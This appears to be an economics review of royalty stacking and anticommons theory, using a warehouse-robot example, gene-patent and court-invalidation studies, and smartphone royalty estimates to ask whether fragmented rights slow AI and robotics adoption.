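# Royalty stacking and fragmented rights as brakes on the spread of AI and robotics

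## What royalty stacking and the anticommons predict

Royalty stacking occurs when several owners set separate royalties on one product and the total exceeds what a single owner of all the rights would charge. It is part of a wider problem that lawyers and economists call the anticommons, in which so many owners can block the use of a resource that people use it too little. Most of the literature deals with medicines, microchips and mobile phones. AI systems and robots raise the same worry because they are also built from things that many parties own.

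A warehouse robot that picks goods off shelves, for example, may depend on rights held by many owners. Its software may use a model whose weights (trained parameters) an AI developer licenses out, perhaps with limits on commercial use. The developer may have trained that model on photographs, video and text whose copyrights belong to thousands of other people. The robot also needs drivers (software that lets a program control hardware) for its arm and AI chip, and the makers of those parts may own the drivers. Other firms may hold patents on the gearboxes in its joints and on its depth sensor. The robot exchanges data with the warehouse's computers using a wireless standard such as Wi-Fi or 5G. Anyone who follows such a standard must license or infringe the patents that are essential to it, known as standard-essential patents (SEPs).

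SEP owners have often promised the standards body to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, but the promise sets no royalty rate. The economist Carl Shapiro complained early on that it was unclear even whether this meant the royalty an owner could have got before the industry settled on the standard or the one it can get afterwards, when nobody can design around the patent any more. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) also popularized the image of a patent thicket, an overlapping set of patents with many owners that a product maker must clear.

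These rights are all complementary, meaning that the robot maker needs all of them and each is worth little without the others. If each owner sets its price independently, what happens to the price of the robot and the number of warehouses that buy one?

### Empty shops and parking permits

The anticommons entered legal debate through real estate. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) asked why many Moscow storefronts stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. He argued that privatisation had created overlapping rights over each shop. Thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies had some say in how commercial property was used, and a would-be shopkeeper needed the agreement of several of them. The name reverses the tragedy of the commons, in which nobody can keep others off a pasture and the herders overgraze it. Heller gave a better illustration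 in *Gridlock Economy* (2010), where he described how barons on the medieval Rhine built castle after castle and collected a toll at each, until boatmen stopped making the journey and the barons became poorer as a result.

Moscow is weak evidence of an anticommons. In *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (2010), Sawers pointed out that informal traders dominate retail in most poor countries, few of which have property rights as fragmented as those the Soviet Union left behind. Scarce credit, taxes, corruption and organised crime all favour businesses small enough to escape notice, and all four were widespread in Russia. Nor did anyone have a count of the empty shops. Sawers's argument about the kiosks is the more convincing one. He also made a broader conceptual objection. Whether something is a commons is a matter of fact, because it depends on whether anyone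 can keep others out, but commentators tend to diagnose an anticommons only after judging that people use something too little. They therefore need to show that vetoes caused the underuse, as well as counting them.

The argument does not depend on the Moscow example. Heller noted in a footnote that no formal economic model of the anticommons existed, and Buchanan and Yoon (2000) supplied one in *Symmetric Tragedies*. They imagined a vacant lot next to a village, where people would like to park. A single owner charges whatever price earns the most. If one person instead sells green permits and another sells red ones, and every driver needs both, each seller sets a price without regard to the other's sales. The two permits together cost more than the single owner's ticket, so more of the lot stands empty. Each further colour, sold by another person, leaves the lot emptier, and parking approaches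 zero as the number of colours grows. At least when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, two people with separate rights to exclude waste as much of the lot's value as two people in a commons, who can both fill it with cars and cannot keep each other out.

By then Heller and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg had applied the idea to patents on biomedical research, which is how most people learned of it.

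### The arithmetic of separate royalties

Augustin Cournot (1838, reprinted in translation 2008) described the pricing problem long before it got its name. He imagined one monopolist who sells copper, another who sells zinc, and buyers who want the two metals only to make brass. His result is easy to derive for the robot.

Suppose that robot sales, Q, fall in a straight line as the price, P, rises, so that Q = 1 − P. The units are set so that nobody buys at a price of 1 and customers take a quantity of 1 at a price of 0. Each of n rights owners sets a royalty per robot. Production costs nothing and manufacturers compete, so the price of a robot is the sum of the royalties on it.

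Take any one of them. Call this owner's royalty r, and write R for the sum of everybody else's. The owner's income is the royalty times the number of robots sold:

r × (1 − R − r)

A higher r brings in more on each robot and loses some sales. The two effects balance where 1 − R − 2r = 0, so the best choice is r = (1 − R)/2. Since all the owners are in the same position they all choose the same r, which makes R equal to (n − 1)r. Put that in, and 2r = 1 − (n − 1)r, or

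r = 1/(n + 1)

The total royalty is therefore n/(n + 1), output is 1/(n + 1), and the owners together earn n/(n + 1)². These are Buchanan and Yoon's formulas for the parking lot, with both constants set to 1.

| Owners | Royalty of each | Total royalty | Output | Income of all owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

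None of the nine owners looks greedy, because each charges a fifth of what the single owner charged. Yet the robot costs nearly twice as much, four out of five of the single owner's customers have gone, and the nine owners together earn almost two thirds less than the single owner did.

Neither of the two owners cuts its royalty, because the one that did would lose income, even though the pair would earn more and customers would be better off. If one owner lowers its royalty from 0.33 to 0.25, sales rise from 0.33 to 0.42. That owner's income falls from 0.111 to 0.104, while the other's rises from 0.111 to 0.139.

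A patent pool avoids this problem. In a pool, several owners license their patents together, usually at one price, and divide the proceeds. A pool of all nine owners would charge the royalty that a single owner would choose. The total royalty would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, output would rise fivefold, and the owners' combined income would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. Cournot saw that consumers also gain when monopolists of complementary goods combine for their own benefit, whereas consumers lose when competing producers combine. According to Gallini (2015), American antitrust authorities are willing to accept pools of complementary patents for much the same reason: the owners would not have been competitors anyway, and the pool solves Cournot's problem.

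The same arithmetic also explains why pools are hard to hold together. Each member of the pool of nine earns 0.028. If one owner leaves and the other eight stay, there are two sellers, the pool and the outsider, and each earns 0.111, so the owner who left earns four times as much as before. The other eight earn 0.014 each, still slightly more than the 0.010 they would get with no pool, so they may well accept this. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, expect this behaviour above all from patent owners who make no products. They cite a study of nine pools in which as many as half to two thirds of the eligible owners stayed out of some pools.

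The main result does not depend on straight-line demand. Shapiro proved that for any ordinary demand curve, the markup with n owners, as a share of the price, is n times what the monopoly formula gives at that price. Nine owners do not therefore charge nine times the monopoly price, because buyers become more sensitive as the price climbs. In the table, nine owners raise it from 0.50 to 0.90. But the shape of the curve does affect how much harm stacking does. *Royalty Stacking and Standard Essential Patents* (Galetovic and Gupta, 2015) works through a family of curves and concludes that either a modest number of owners nearly wipes out a market, or buyers hardly respond to price and stacking hardly matters, with little room in between. With straight-line demand, ten owners leave 9.1 per cent of the output that customers would buy with no royalties, and a hundred owners leave 1 per cent. Phones,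 which have many SEP owners, are therefore a hard test of the theory.

They also showed that when there are many owners, royalties absorb most of the savings from cheaper production. If each robot costs c to make, the steps above give a total royalty of n(1 − c)/(n + 1). When c falls by 0.10, nine owners raise their combined royalty by 0.09 and the customer saves only 0.01. If this is true, it is perhaps the theory's most worrying implication for robots, since their advocates count on falling hardware costs to spread them.

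Interested parties have paid for much of this literature. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded Lemley and Shapiro's article, though the two say its conclusions are their own. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, a large licensor of phone patents.

### What the result takes for granted

The derivation assumes that every right is essential, every owner enforces it, every royalty is charged per unit, and the owners do not coordinate. Real licensing departs from all four assumptions.

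A lump sum does not make the next robot more expensive to produce, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to raise the price. A monopoly manufacturer that pays nine owners fixed fees will charge 0.50 and sell 0.50, just as it would with one owner or none, as long as the fees total less than its profit of 0.25. If they total more, it makes no robots at all. A stack of fixed fees therefore does not reduce the sales of a firm that enters the market, but it can keep firms out, and a large firm can meet the fees more easily than a small one. A two-part tariff, a fixed sum plus a price per unit, can also avoid reducing sales. Toxvaerd's *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* treats such tariffs as equivalent to bargaining over price and quantity together, which is efficient for the two parties, and contrasts them with flat posted prices.

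Spulber (2017), in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, takes the point furthest. In his model, the owners of complementary inputs offer supply schedules and then bargain with each producer instead of posting a price, and Cournot's effect disappears. Output is the same as if one owner held all the inputs, and in the 2016 working paper total input prices are even lower than a single owner would charge. Spulber (2016), in *Patent Licensing and Bargaining with Innovative Complements and Substitutes*, reaches a similar result for patent royalties. Spulber's model seems more realistic than Cournot's for SEPs, because their owners negotiate confidential deals with manufacturers one at a time. It fits badly where an owner publishes a price list for thousands of small users.

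Manufacturers who own patents can also limit royalty stacking through cross-licences, in which two owners let each other use their patents, often with little or no payment. A cross-licence with no running royalty adds nothing to the stack. Even without a signed agreement, the threat of a counter-suit can keep demands down. This may explain why semiconductor firms patent more of their own inventions when the rights they need from outsiders are widely scattered, a finding by Rosemarie Ziedonis that Lemley and Shapiro cite. Neither cross-licensing nor the threat of a counter-suit helps against an owner with no products, who has nothing to be counter-sued over. By Lemley and Shapiro's figures, such owners filed 30 to 40 per cent of patent suits in computing and electronics.

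The price of a substitute, such as a different gearbox that works nearly as well, caps the royalty an owner can charge for the patented one. If seven of the nine rights on the robot have free alternatives, the owners of the other two charge a total of 0.67 and the other seven owners get nothing. Substitutes also reverse the case for pooling, because owners of rival gearbox patents who license together end the competition that kept royalties low. Shapiro therefore wanted antitrust law to welcome package licences for complements but not for substitutes.

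People also ignore patents. A patent adds nothing to n if nobody enforces it or if users infringe it without anyone noticing. *Mitigating 'anticommons' harms to research in science and technology* (David, 2011) recounts interviews with university scientists who had ignored patents. So the usually quoted figure, the number of patents that cover a product, may far exceed the number of royalties its maker pays. The number of separate owners who would go to court is a much better guide to how many royalties are paid, though it is much harder to find out.

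### Four brakes that look alike

A firm that drops a product "because of the patents" may have run into any of several obstacles that call for different remedies. Heller himself quotes the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb giving two separate reasons why it would not investigate more than fifty proteins: patent holders "either would not allow it or were demanding unreasonable royalties".

In the table, stacked royalties are what slows adoption. Every right is for sale and the owners are easy to find, so the only problem is that the combined royalties are too high, and pooling the rights solves it.

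Transaction costs are the costs of finding owners, negotiating with them and checking compliance, apart from the royalty. (David counts the search separately.) They can stop a project even if every owner would accept a tiny royalty. To make *Eyes on the Prize*, a fourteen-hour television history of the civil rights movement, the filmmakers used footage from 82 archives, almost 275 photographs from another 93, and some 120 songs. Many of the licences ran out after the first broadcast. According to Heller, clearing the rights again took nearly twenty years, donors contributed more than $600,000, and volunteers did much of the work. Some of that money went on fees, but the number of negotiations was a burden in itself. A specialised intermediary can reduce these costs, as can a law that gives everyone permission at a set price.

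Hold-up is the demand for a higher royalty after the user has sunk money into a product and cannot easily change it. Even a single owner can do this by threatening an injunction, a court order to stop making, selling or using something that infringes a right. Lemley and Shapiro give the example of a patented feature that adds $1 to the value of each unit. If the patent has a 40 per cent chance of winning in court and the two sides bargain equally well, their benchmark royalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × $1, or $0.20. But if the product sells for $40 and costs $10 to make, an injunction puts $30 a unit at risk. With ten such patents, each owner could get as much as $3, fifteen times the benchmark, before the manufacturer would do better to stop production. A manufacturer who finds the patent early still pays more than the benchmark. Designing around a doubtful patent means giving up the feature for certain,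 so in the early negotiation the manufacturer pays as if the patent were sure to win in court, which is $0.50 in this example. Lemley and Shapiro cite the BlackBerry as a real case. Its maker settled for $612.5 million after a jury had awarded about $33.5 million, although the award covered only part of the patent's remaining life.

American courts used to grant injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won, but in 2006 the Supreme Court, in *eBay v. MercExchange*, told them to apply a four-factor test to each case. Scholars also disagree about whether hold-up was ever as costly as Lemley and Shapiro thought. Sidak (2008), in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, replied that they had overlooked the harm to future innovation if courts made injunctions harder to get. Elhauge (2008), in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking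 Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties*, went further and argued that stacking tends to leave royalties at or below the optimal rate. Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a royalty, since one that is too small to repay inventors properly can still be large enough to deter a warehouse from buying a robot.

The remaining obstacle is refusal at any price. An AI developer may refuse to license its model to a competitor on any terms, and Buchanan and Yoon mention the "genuine zealot", whom no payment would persuade. Refusal by one owner of an essential right differs from an anticommons, though both can leave a useful thing idle, because that owner would still refuse if it held every right. Fragmentation does raise the odds of meeting such an owner. If each owner independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, nine owners will all agree 63 per cent of the time, and fifty will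 all agree 8 per cent of the time. The test for distinguishing the two problems is whether a single owner of all the rights would have licensed them.

### Predictions to test

Underuse is hard to observe because, as Heller says, innovators don't advertise the projects they abandon. Researchers can instead look for the effects that stacking should have on prices, adoption, or later inventions that build on the protected one. The arithmetic implies four such effects.

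1. Total royalties rise with the number of owners. Most of the rise should come early, since the second owner adds 0.17 to the total and the ninth only 0.01. A study of products that already have dozens of owners could easily miss it.

2. Use falls as the number of owners grows. If sales boom while owners multiply, then either demand has grown fast enough to hide the loss or the stack is much smaller than the model implies.

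3. Removing a right raises use, for instance when a court strikes a patent down. The size of the effect depends on what remains. Going from two owners to one lifts output by half, going from nine to eight lifts it by 11 per cent, and removing one of several essential patents that belong to the same owner should do nothing. A rise in use would not by itself prove stacking, because the same ruling also ends any hold-up or refusal by that owner.

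4. Pooling raises use, so long as the pool brings together rights that users need jointly. Some of the gain may come from having one contract to sign in place of nine, so a researcher would want to see the total royalty fall as well. A pool of substitutes should have the opposite effect, with higher royalties and lower use.

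## Gene patents and invalidated patents: the most direct tests

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), Heller and Eisenberg warned that patents on the inputs to medical research could stop scientists from developing new medicines and diagnostic tests. Universities and biotechnology firms had begun to patent gene fragments, cell receptors and laboratory animals, which earlier scientists would have published and left for anyone to use. Heller and Eisenberg worried that different owners might patent separate fragments of one gene, so that a firm would need rights to every fragment before it could work on the protein. Owners of research tools might also demand "reach-through" rights, a claim on whatever a user later discovered with the tool, so that a drug developed with five such tools would carry five royalties.

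The best-known offender was DuPont. It held the licence to the OncoMouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists engineered to develop cancer and that Harvard patented in 1988. Murray and Stern (2005) recount in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* that DuPont demanded reach-through rights and wanted to review publications of research that used the mouse.

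For several years, the debate relied on stories like this one. When economists began measuring effects, they mostly looked at follow-on research, meaning the later papers, patents and products that build on a protected discovery. Follow-on research differs from adoption, which is how many people use a product, and a right can hold back one without the other.

### Asking the scientists

For a chapter in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), Walsh, Arora and Cohen conducted 70 interviews at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. Hardly anyone could name a worthwhile project that patents on research tools had stopped. Firms took licences, invented around the patents, switched to public databases or went to court. University scientists often used the patented tool without asking. Genetic diagnostics were the main exception, where the interviewers found some patents that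 interfered with university research.

Walsh, Cho and Cohen followed this up with *View from the Bench* (2005), a survey of several hundred academic biomedical researchers. In the previous two years, none of the researchers in their random sample had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and about 1 per cent had been delayed. Only about 5 per cent regularly checked whether patents covered what they were using. They had far more trouble getting materials such as cell lines, reagents and mice, and nearly a fifth said their latest request for a material had been refused. Scientists can infringe a patent without telling anyone, but they need another laboratory's cooperation to get its cell lines.

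Surveys can only detect projects that somebody at least considered. They miss companies that were never founded, and a biologist who drifted away from a heavily patented receptor ten years ago has no stopped project to report. To find this missing work, researchers need to compare similar discoveries, some with rights attached and some without.

### Papers before and after the patent

Murray and Stern used the delay in granting patents to make such a comparison. Scientists often submit a paper on a discovery and apply for a patent on it at about the same time, but the paper comes out within months and the patent takes years. Of 340 articles in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, 169 had a matching American patent, granted on average 37.5 months after the article. Other scientists could therefore build on the discovery for about three years with no patent in force.

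Murray and Stern compared how often later scientific papers cited each article before and after its patent was granted, using unpatented articles from the same journal as a comparison group. After the grant, articles received 9 to 17 per cent fewer citations than expected without it. An article that would have received 20 citations in a year would get 17 or 18. The shortfall grew over time and was largest for articles by public-sector authors.

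This effect is modest, and it is hard to explain given that scientists rarely check for patents. Perhaps owners contact scientists only after the patent is granted. Some of the research may also have moved into companies that publish less, in which case the fall in citations exaggerates the fall in research. Murray and Stern call it an anticommons effect, but they looked at one patent at a time, and a single owner acting alone could have caused the same drop.

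### Two answers for genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990 to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical bases in human DNA. Under its rules, laboratories posted new sequences online within 24 hours for anyone to use. A private company, Celera, began its own sequencing in 1999, disclosed an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, Celera alone held the sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the 27,882 in the data.

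Celera controlled these genes by contract. Anyone could view the data on a website or a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it. Academics could use it in non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and other non-profit institutions $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. They paid even though they knew the genes would be free within two years. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a further licence.

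*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared Celera's genes with others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Some of that gap arose not from Celera's terms but because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance early, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. Williams used two further comparisons to address this. The first followed the same genes over time and found that a gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera controlled it, a drop of about 45 per cent relative to the average. The second looked only at Celera's genes, of which the public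 project resequenced 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene does not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year under Celera's control was close to random. The two groups soon attracted papers at similar rates, but scientists had still linked a smaller share of the 2003 group to some trait or disease, by an amount consistent with the permanent loss of a year's research.

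Overall, Williams estimates the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of follow-on research and product development. Murray and other colleagues had found that ending the restrictions on DuPont's mice raised citations to the affected papers by 20 to 40 per cent.

Williams's data on diagnostic tests come closer to measuring adoption than most of this literature does, but they show only whether a laboratory lists a test, not how many patients took it. The figure for tests also comes from the first comparison, which is the one most likely to be distorted by the difference in promise between the two sets of genes. Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and sequencing the whole genome earlier may have been worth more than the research lost on 6 per cent of the genes.

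*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents, by contrast, had no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation, on average. The paper matched the exact gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than unpatented ones even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would make patents look too favorable to follow-on innovation. The paper avoided this problem in two ways, and both gave the same result. It compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones, and it used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make a grant partly a matter of luck.

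The difference most likely arose because Celera could withhold its data until users accepted its terms. A patent applicant, by contrast, has to publish the sequence, so anyone can read it, and the owner must then notice an infringement and think it worth a lawsuit. University laboratories are poor targets for such lawsuits. Celera also applied for patents on genes in its database, but most of those applications failed. The surveys are consistent with this explanation, since scientists disregarded patents but struggled to obtain mice. An AI developer that keeps its training data or model weights on its own servers has the same kind of control as Celera, without needing a patent.

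### When a court strikes a patent down

Genes are a narrow test of a theory about phones and robots. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, covered every field by studying patents that courts had invalidated. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears all American patent appeals. For each case, a computer draws three judges at random, subject to their availability, and the majority decides. The judge most favourable to patent owners voted to invalidate in 24 per cent of cases, and the least favourable in 76 per cent. If three judges each vote to invalidate 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, they invalidate the patent in about 22 per cent of cases. If each votes to invalidate 50 per cent of the time, they invalidate it in half of them. Because the draw is unrelated to how promising the technology is, it is about as close to an experiment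 as patent law offers.

Galasso and Schankerman collected 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008 and counted how often other owners' patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the ruling. Applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has invalidated them, so a ruling did not change the duty to cite.

In a simple comparison, invalidated patents and those upheld later received about the same number of citations. But owners probably fight harder for patents on promising technology, which would hide any blocking effect. When Galasso and Schankerman isolated the part of the outcome due to the random assignment of judges, they found that invalidation raised citations by about 50 per cent. This well-known estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 3 to 120 per cent, and a less efficient version of the same calculation gives 218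 per cent.

The timing supports the idea that the patents had been blocking later inventions. Citations began to rise only after the first two years following a ruling, and the increase lasted until about the seventh year. If newspaper coverage had caused the increase by drawing attention to the patent, citations would have risen sooner. There was no effect for patents that were already more than 15 years old and therefore close to expiry.

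#### Which fields, and which firms

The effect varies widely by field. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that invalidation raises citations by 178 per cent in computers and communications, 203 per cent in electronics, and 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology. They find no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology.

The electronics figure should be read with caution because it depends on how Galasso and Schankerman classified the field. They treated electronics as "complex", meaning that its products contain many patentable parts, and calculated its effect from the pattern across all complex fields. When they used only the electronics cases, the estimate turned negative and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect in computing still appears when only computing cases are used, though the implied rise of nearly 1,000 per cent is too large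 to take literally. There is therefore reasonable evidence that some patents block follow-on work in computing, but little evidence specific to electronics. For robots, this means the effect appears in the field that covers their software but not in the one that covers their gearboxes.

Invalidation also had a larger effect where ownership was scattered. In fields where the four largest owners held a below-median share of patents, it raised citations by 168 per cent. In more concentrated fields the rise was about 9 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the anticommons itself, because the others compare the presence of one right with its absence, without accounting for how many other owners there are.

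Yet royalty stacking alone makes a 168 per cent increase in citations hard to explain. In the linear model, output rises by only 100 per cent when the sole right on a product disappears. The comparison is rough because citations don't measure output. Still, when the loss of a single patent has such a large effect, it looks as if others had failed to reach any deal with its owner.

Galasso and Schankerman have a simple model of how that can happen. Suppose that an improvement costs $6 million to develop and is worth either $7 million or $10 million to its developer. The developer knows which, but the patent owner does not and makes a single offer. Every developer would accept a fee of $1 million, but only one with a $10 million product would accept $4 million. If the two values are equally likely, the high fee earns the owner $2 million on average and the low fee $1 million. The owner therefore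 asks for $4 million, and half of the projects are not developed, although each would have been worth more than it cost.

Removing the patent also has a drawback in the model. Two rivals can now develop the same improvement, but only one can patent it, so each sometimes holds back for fear of losing the race. With these numbers, somebody develops the improvement 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the patent. But if only one product in five were worth $10 million, the patent owner would earn more by charging the low fee, and every project would go ahead. Striking down the patent would then reduce the chance that somebody develops the improvement from 100 per cent to 58 per cent.

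In the data, the deals that fail are between large patent owners and small developers. When a court invalidated a patent held by a large firm (one with more than 102 patents in the previous five years), citations to it from small firms rose by about 520 per cent. The effect was not significant for any other pairing of firm sizes. This fits what Lemley and Shapiro would predict about bargaining power, since small firms have few patents to offer in a cross-licence or use in a counter-suit. Their concern about owners who make no products does not fit the results, because only 12 of the cases involved any of 50 leading firms of that type, and excluding those cases did not change the findings.

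Citations are an imperfect measure of research, and some of the increase may be work that developers switched from rival patents. Galasso and Schankerman looked for a matching fall in citations to similar patents and estimate that switching explains at most about a fifth of the increase. For medical instruments, they could also count requests for Food and Drug Administration approval, which American manufacturers need to sell a device. In 121 cases about such instruments, requests for approval of related devices also rose after a patent was invalidated.

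### Projects nobody began

The judge-assignment design partly addresses the complaint that surveys miss work that never started. After a large firm lost a patent, the number of different small firms citing it rose by 285 per cent. Many of these firms presumably had no earlier project for an interviewer to ask about. Williams's comparison can also detect missing projects. If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests by 2009, though these totals don't account for Celera's genes being less promising.

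The design still misses patents that deter everyone else from the field, because a court can invalidate a patent only after someone disputes it. The patents that reach the Federal Circuit are also few and valuable. Its validity rulings covered only 877 of the 1.8 million patents that the United States granted between 1980 and 1999. As Galasso and Schankerman acknowledge, disputes also tend to arise where there is more scope for follow-on work, so the average patent probably blocks less than the ones they studied.

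The test could miss a true anticommons. If a developer needs licences from ten patent owners and a court removes the need for one, nine remain, and the project may still not go ahead. The finding of no effect in mechanical technology could mean that patents there do no harm, or that invalidating one patent is too small a change to help.

Invalidating a drug patent can increase adoption of the drug without increasing follow-on research. In January 2005 the Federal Circuit struck down Merck's patent on the once-a-week version of Fosamax, then the leading osteoporosis drug. Galasso and Schankerman find that rulings against drug patents do not significantly increase citations or clinical trials. But up to a quarter of the drug rulings in their sample came from disputes with generic manufacturers, whose business is to sell cheaper copies. When a generic manufacturer wins, many more patients may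 be able to afford the medicine, but citation counts would not measure that increase.

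## Smartphones: predicted and measured patent royalties

Economists have estimated the total patent royalties on smartphones and can compare that total with the theory's prediction. This is a broader test than a court ruling on one patent, which provides little information about the combined burden of a hundred others.

Phones are also the hardest test of the theory so far. By Galetovic and Gupta's count, the number of firms that owned SEPs for cellular standards grew from 2 in 1994 to 130 in 2013. *An Estimate of the Average Cumulative Royalty Yield* (Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki, 2018) reports that owners have declared about 150,000 mobile SEPs worldwide. Nobody audits these declarations, and people in the industry often guess that half or more of the patents are not essential. Even so, 130 separate owners would be enough to eliminate nearly all sales in Cournot's model with a straight-line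 demand curve.

In fact, annual sales rose from 29 million devices in 1994 to 1.8 billion in 2013, and the number of manufacturers rose from one to 43. This growth alone is weak evidence against stacking, though Galetovic and Gupta count it as evidence, because the model also predicts sixty times the sales if sixty times as many people want a phone, however high the royalties are. Falling prices are stronger evidence. Phones of a given generation became roughly 11 to 25 per cent cheaper each year after inflation, whereas the model predicts that 130 patent owners would have absorbed almost all the savings from cheaper production. Some of that fall may have happened only because buyers would pay less for a 3G phone once 4G phones were on sale, but successive generations also went on sale at lower and lower prices.

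### Adding up the demands

Lemley and Shapiro's article on stacking collected estimates that put royalties at 20 to 40 per cent of the price of a phone. Some of these estimates added up what patent owners asked for. Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett (2014), in *The Smartphone Royalty Stack*, did this for a whole smartphone, one component at a time. They assumed a $400 phone and used announced royalty rates where they could find them and demands from lawsuits where they could not.

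For LTE, the main 4G standard, Qualcomm announced a rate of 3.25 per cent of the phone's price, or $13. Motorola asked for 2.25 per cent, or $9, and Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei for 1.5 per cent each, or $6. Armstrong and colleagues give a total of $54 for LTE, although the rates they count sum to nearly $59. They also include $50 for Wi-Fi, $10.60 for the video standard H.264, $5 to $8 for the operating system and about a dollar for audio. This brings the total to $121 to $124, roughly what all the phone's physical components cost. The chip that handles the cellular connection cost $10 to $13.

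They acknowledged that their method did not account for cross-licences or for patents that a chip supplier had already licensed on its customers' behalf, and they suspected that negotiation would lower some of the announced rates. But the total could also be too low, because the firms in their LTE table owned only 50 to 60 per cent of the declared LTE patents, and Samsung, the second-largest owner, had not announced a rate. They concluded that stacking might be an important reason why so few manufacturers made money on smartphones.

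A royalty of $120 per smartphone, on sales of about 1.5 billion a year, would have given patent owners $180 billion a year. Nobody could find companies with licensing revenue close to that.

### Following the money

Manufacturers rarely disclose what they pay for patents, but listed companies that receive royalties have to report large sources of revenue to their investors. In 2015 Keith Mallinson, an industry analyst at his own consultancy, WiseHarbor, used such reports to estimate the cumulative royalty yield, which is all patent royalties paid on a product divided by the value of its sales. He estimated that royalties for cellular standard-essential patents were at most about $20 billion, or 5 per cent of handset sales. *What Aggregate Royalty Do Manufacturers of Mobile Phones Pay* (Sidak, 2016) repeated the estimate and found 4 to 5 per cent, including a generous allowance for cross-licences.

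Galetovic and colleagues widened the search to patents on video, audio, chips and operating systems. They identified 39 potential licensors, ten of which had effectively no licensing revenue in 2016. The other 29 collected between $1.6 million and $7.7 billion each, and $14.2 billion in all. This was 3.3 per cent of that year's phone sales of $425.1 billion. If smartphones bore the whole cost, it came to $9.60 per phone, or 3.4 per cent of the average smartphone price.

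About three quarters of the $14.2 billion comes from companies that report their licensing revenue directly. For the rest, Galetovic and colleagues relied on published fee schedules, press reports and interviews, and used high estimates where they had to guess. Huawei disclosed little, for example, so they assumed that it earned as much as InterDigital, an established American licensor. Their worst case assumes that they missed $2 billion of royalties and that 30 per cent of smartphones generated none, so the full $16.2 billion came from the other 70 per cent. The yield on those phones would still be only 5.6 per cent.

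The table below applies both methods to the same $400 phone. Its right-hand column shows each licensor's 2016 revenue divided by the $415.2 billion that smartphones sold for, then multiplied by $400.

| Patent owner | Announced demand | Share of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | $13.00 | $7.38 |
| Nokia and Alcatel-Lucent (merged in 2016) | $14.00 | $1.12 |
| Ericsson | $6.00 | $1.12 |
| Huawei (revenue assumed) | $6.00 | $0.63 |
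| All others | $82–85 | $3.42 |
| Total | $121–124 | $13.67 |

Qualcomm collected 54 per cent of all the royalties, and its announced rate was fairly close to what it received. If no royalties were paid on 30 per cent of smartphones, Qualcomm received about $10.50 for each of the others. The same adjustment raises Nokia's figure only to $1.60, compared with announced rates of $14. So most of the gap between announced and collected royalties comes from owners other than the largest one, and that is where stacking should have caused harm.

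Both sides of this debate had interests in the outcome. Armstrong was a vice president and lawyer at Intel, a supplier of phone chips, and Mueller and Syrett worked for WilmerHale, a law firm that had represented Intel and Apple. Haber directs the Hoover Institution working group that published the 2018 estimate and supported Galetovic's research. The group's major donors have included Qualcomm, Microsoft and Pfizer, though it accepts only unrestricted gifts. Zaretzki runs a patent-strategy consultancy but took no money from clients for the study. Mallinson and Sidak are also consultants. These interests may have influenced what each side chose to count, but the ninefold difference in the table comes mainly from comparing the royalties patent owners ask for with the royalties they receive.

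### What Cournot's owners would have charged

*Is There an Anti-commons Tragedy in the Smartphone Industry?*, a companion paper, calculates that stacking should have produced a royalty yield of nearly 80 per cent, and that even a single monopolist holding every patent would have taken nearly 67 per cent. The measured yield for 2015 was 3.4 per cent.

Figures from *Cellular SEP Royalties and 5G* (2023), a later chapter from the same group, lead to almost the same predictions. The chapter draws a straight demand line through the 2016 market, in which people bought 1.42 billion smartphones at an average of $298. It puts the buyers' surplus, the extra they would have been willing to pay, at $784 billion, which implies that sales would stop at a price of about $1,402. Without its $10 of royalties the phone would cost $288, leaving patent owners a gap of $1,114 to exploit between that price and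 $1,402.

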